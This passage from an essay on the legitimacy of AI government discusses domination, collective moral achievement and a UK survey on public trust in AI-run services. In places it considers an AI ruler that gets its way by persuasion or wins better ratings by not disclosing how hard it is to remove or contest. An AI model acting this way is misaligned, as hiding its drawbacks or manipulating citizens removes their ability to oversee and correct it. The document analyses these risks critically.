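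Philip Pettit's objection rests on his definition of freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates you if they have uncontrolled power to interfere arbitrarily in your life, even if they never use it. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but only as long as the master stays kind. Similarly, even a perfectly benevolent AI ruler would dominate citizens who had no effective control over it.

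The usual remedy for domination is to reform institutions. Rost doubts that this would work with an AI ruler, because the domination would come from the capability gap itself. That seems only partly right, since a more capable ruler still needs some means of making people do things. If it had to act through human police officers who could refuse its orders, its capability would give it less power. Citizens could also check some of its means of coercion without being as capable as it is. As Rost points out, nuclear inspectors don't have to be as capable as the people they inspect, because they can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. Citizens could similarly count the ruler's armed drones, although Rost is right that nobody can count an AI system's abilities that way. This wouldn't protect them from a ruler that got its way by persuasion.

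People can also contest a decision without understanding it better than the ruler does. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed European Union law on the right to collective action, which was enough to force a review. The procedure exists for complaints that a matter should be left to national governments, but according to legal scholars whom Rost cites, the parliaments mostly objected to the law's political merits. The European Commission could legally have gone ahead, but it withdrew the proposal, saying that it lacked support among the member states' governments. A binding version of this procedure would give citizens some real control over an AI ruler, however wide the capability gap was. Citizens would sometimes block excellent policies, but someone who shares Pettit's view of freedom may accept that.

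In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy, or rule by the most competent, don't apply when the ruler is an AI system. He rejects epistocracy because of a different objection, the Collective Moral Achievement Objection. He thinks that under any form of epistocracy, a people lacks an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement together, even if its members can still do so individually.

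Suppose a country abolishes the death penalty after forty years of argument, during which most of its citizens change their minds. The citizens have achieved something as a people. If an AI ruler had abolished it on its first day in office, the law would be the same and fewer prisoners would have died, but the change would not have been the citizens' achievement.

The prisoners might reasonably say that their lives mattered more than other people's moral record. So the objection seems too weak to rule out AI government when the alternative is very bad, though it gives citizens a reason to decide some moral questions themselves. The objection also raises a puzzle about representative democracy, where officials already make most decisions. One reason to credit citizens with what their government achieves is that they chose it and could have removed it. If they can't judge an AI ruler well enough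 to make that choice meaningful, they have less claim to share the credit for its achievements.

### What people say about control

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how people react when government hands tasks to AI. They recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through an online panel, with the sample matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed answers from 1,198 of them. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

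Each participant read three descriptions of how government might handle tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions, each in one of five randomly chosen versions. In one version, people did the work. In another, AI did routine work faster or more consistently. The other three described the same benefits, but each added a different problem: the government could no longer manage without the AI, people could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody knew how it made them. After each description, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements about trusting the government and about losing control.

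| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| AI, hard to reverse | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| AI, hard to contest | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| AI, hard to assess | 2.7 | 5.4 |

The benefits of AI raised trust by half a point, but people also felt less in control. When they learned of any of the three problems, trust fell below its level under human officials, and the feeling of lost control rose by more than a point. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success", because governments may adopt AI for its early benefits and lose public support later, as people learn about the drawbacks.

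The overall effects are clear, but it is harder to say what caused them. The version about assessment also said that critics suspected the AI of favouring certain groups, such as wealthy taxpayers, and other versions mentioned layoffs and uncorrected errors. Participants may have been reacting partly to these details. Human officials were always described as slow or inconsistent, so some of the rise in trust may have come from faster tax refunds, regardless of who provided them. For welfare alone, two of the three falls in trust could have been due to chance. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and the AI in them processed forms or scored risks, which is far less than ruling a country.

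Studies like this can show whether people are likely to accept a government, which affects whether they obey it willingly and how long it lasts. This one also suggests that many people want more from government than good results, since the same benefits didn't satisfy them once they had heard about the problems.

Whether people accept a ruler doesn't settle whether they should, since they may support one that has no right to rule or distrust one that deserves their support. They can also be wrong about how much control they have. Few taxpayers had much control over the officials who processed their returns, so it isn't clear how much control they would lose if software took over the routine checks.

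Trust also depends on what people have been told. The AI in the benefits-only version may have been just as hard to assess, contest or replace, but participants trusted the government more because they had not been told about these problems. A ruler that did not disclose how hard it was to remove could therefore expect better ratings than one that did.
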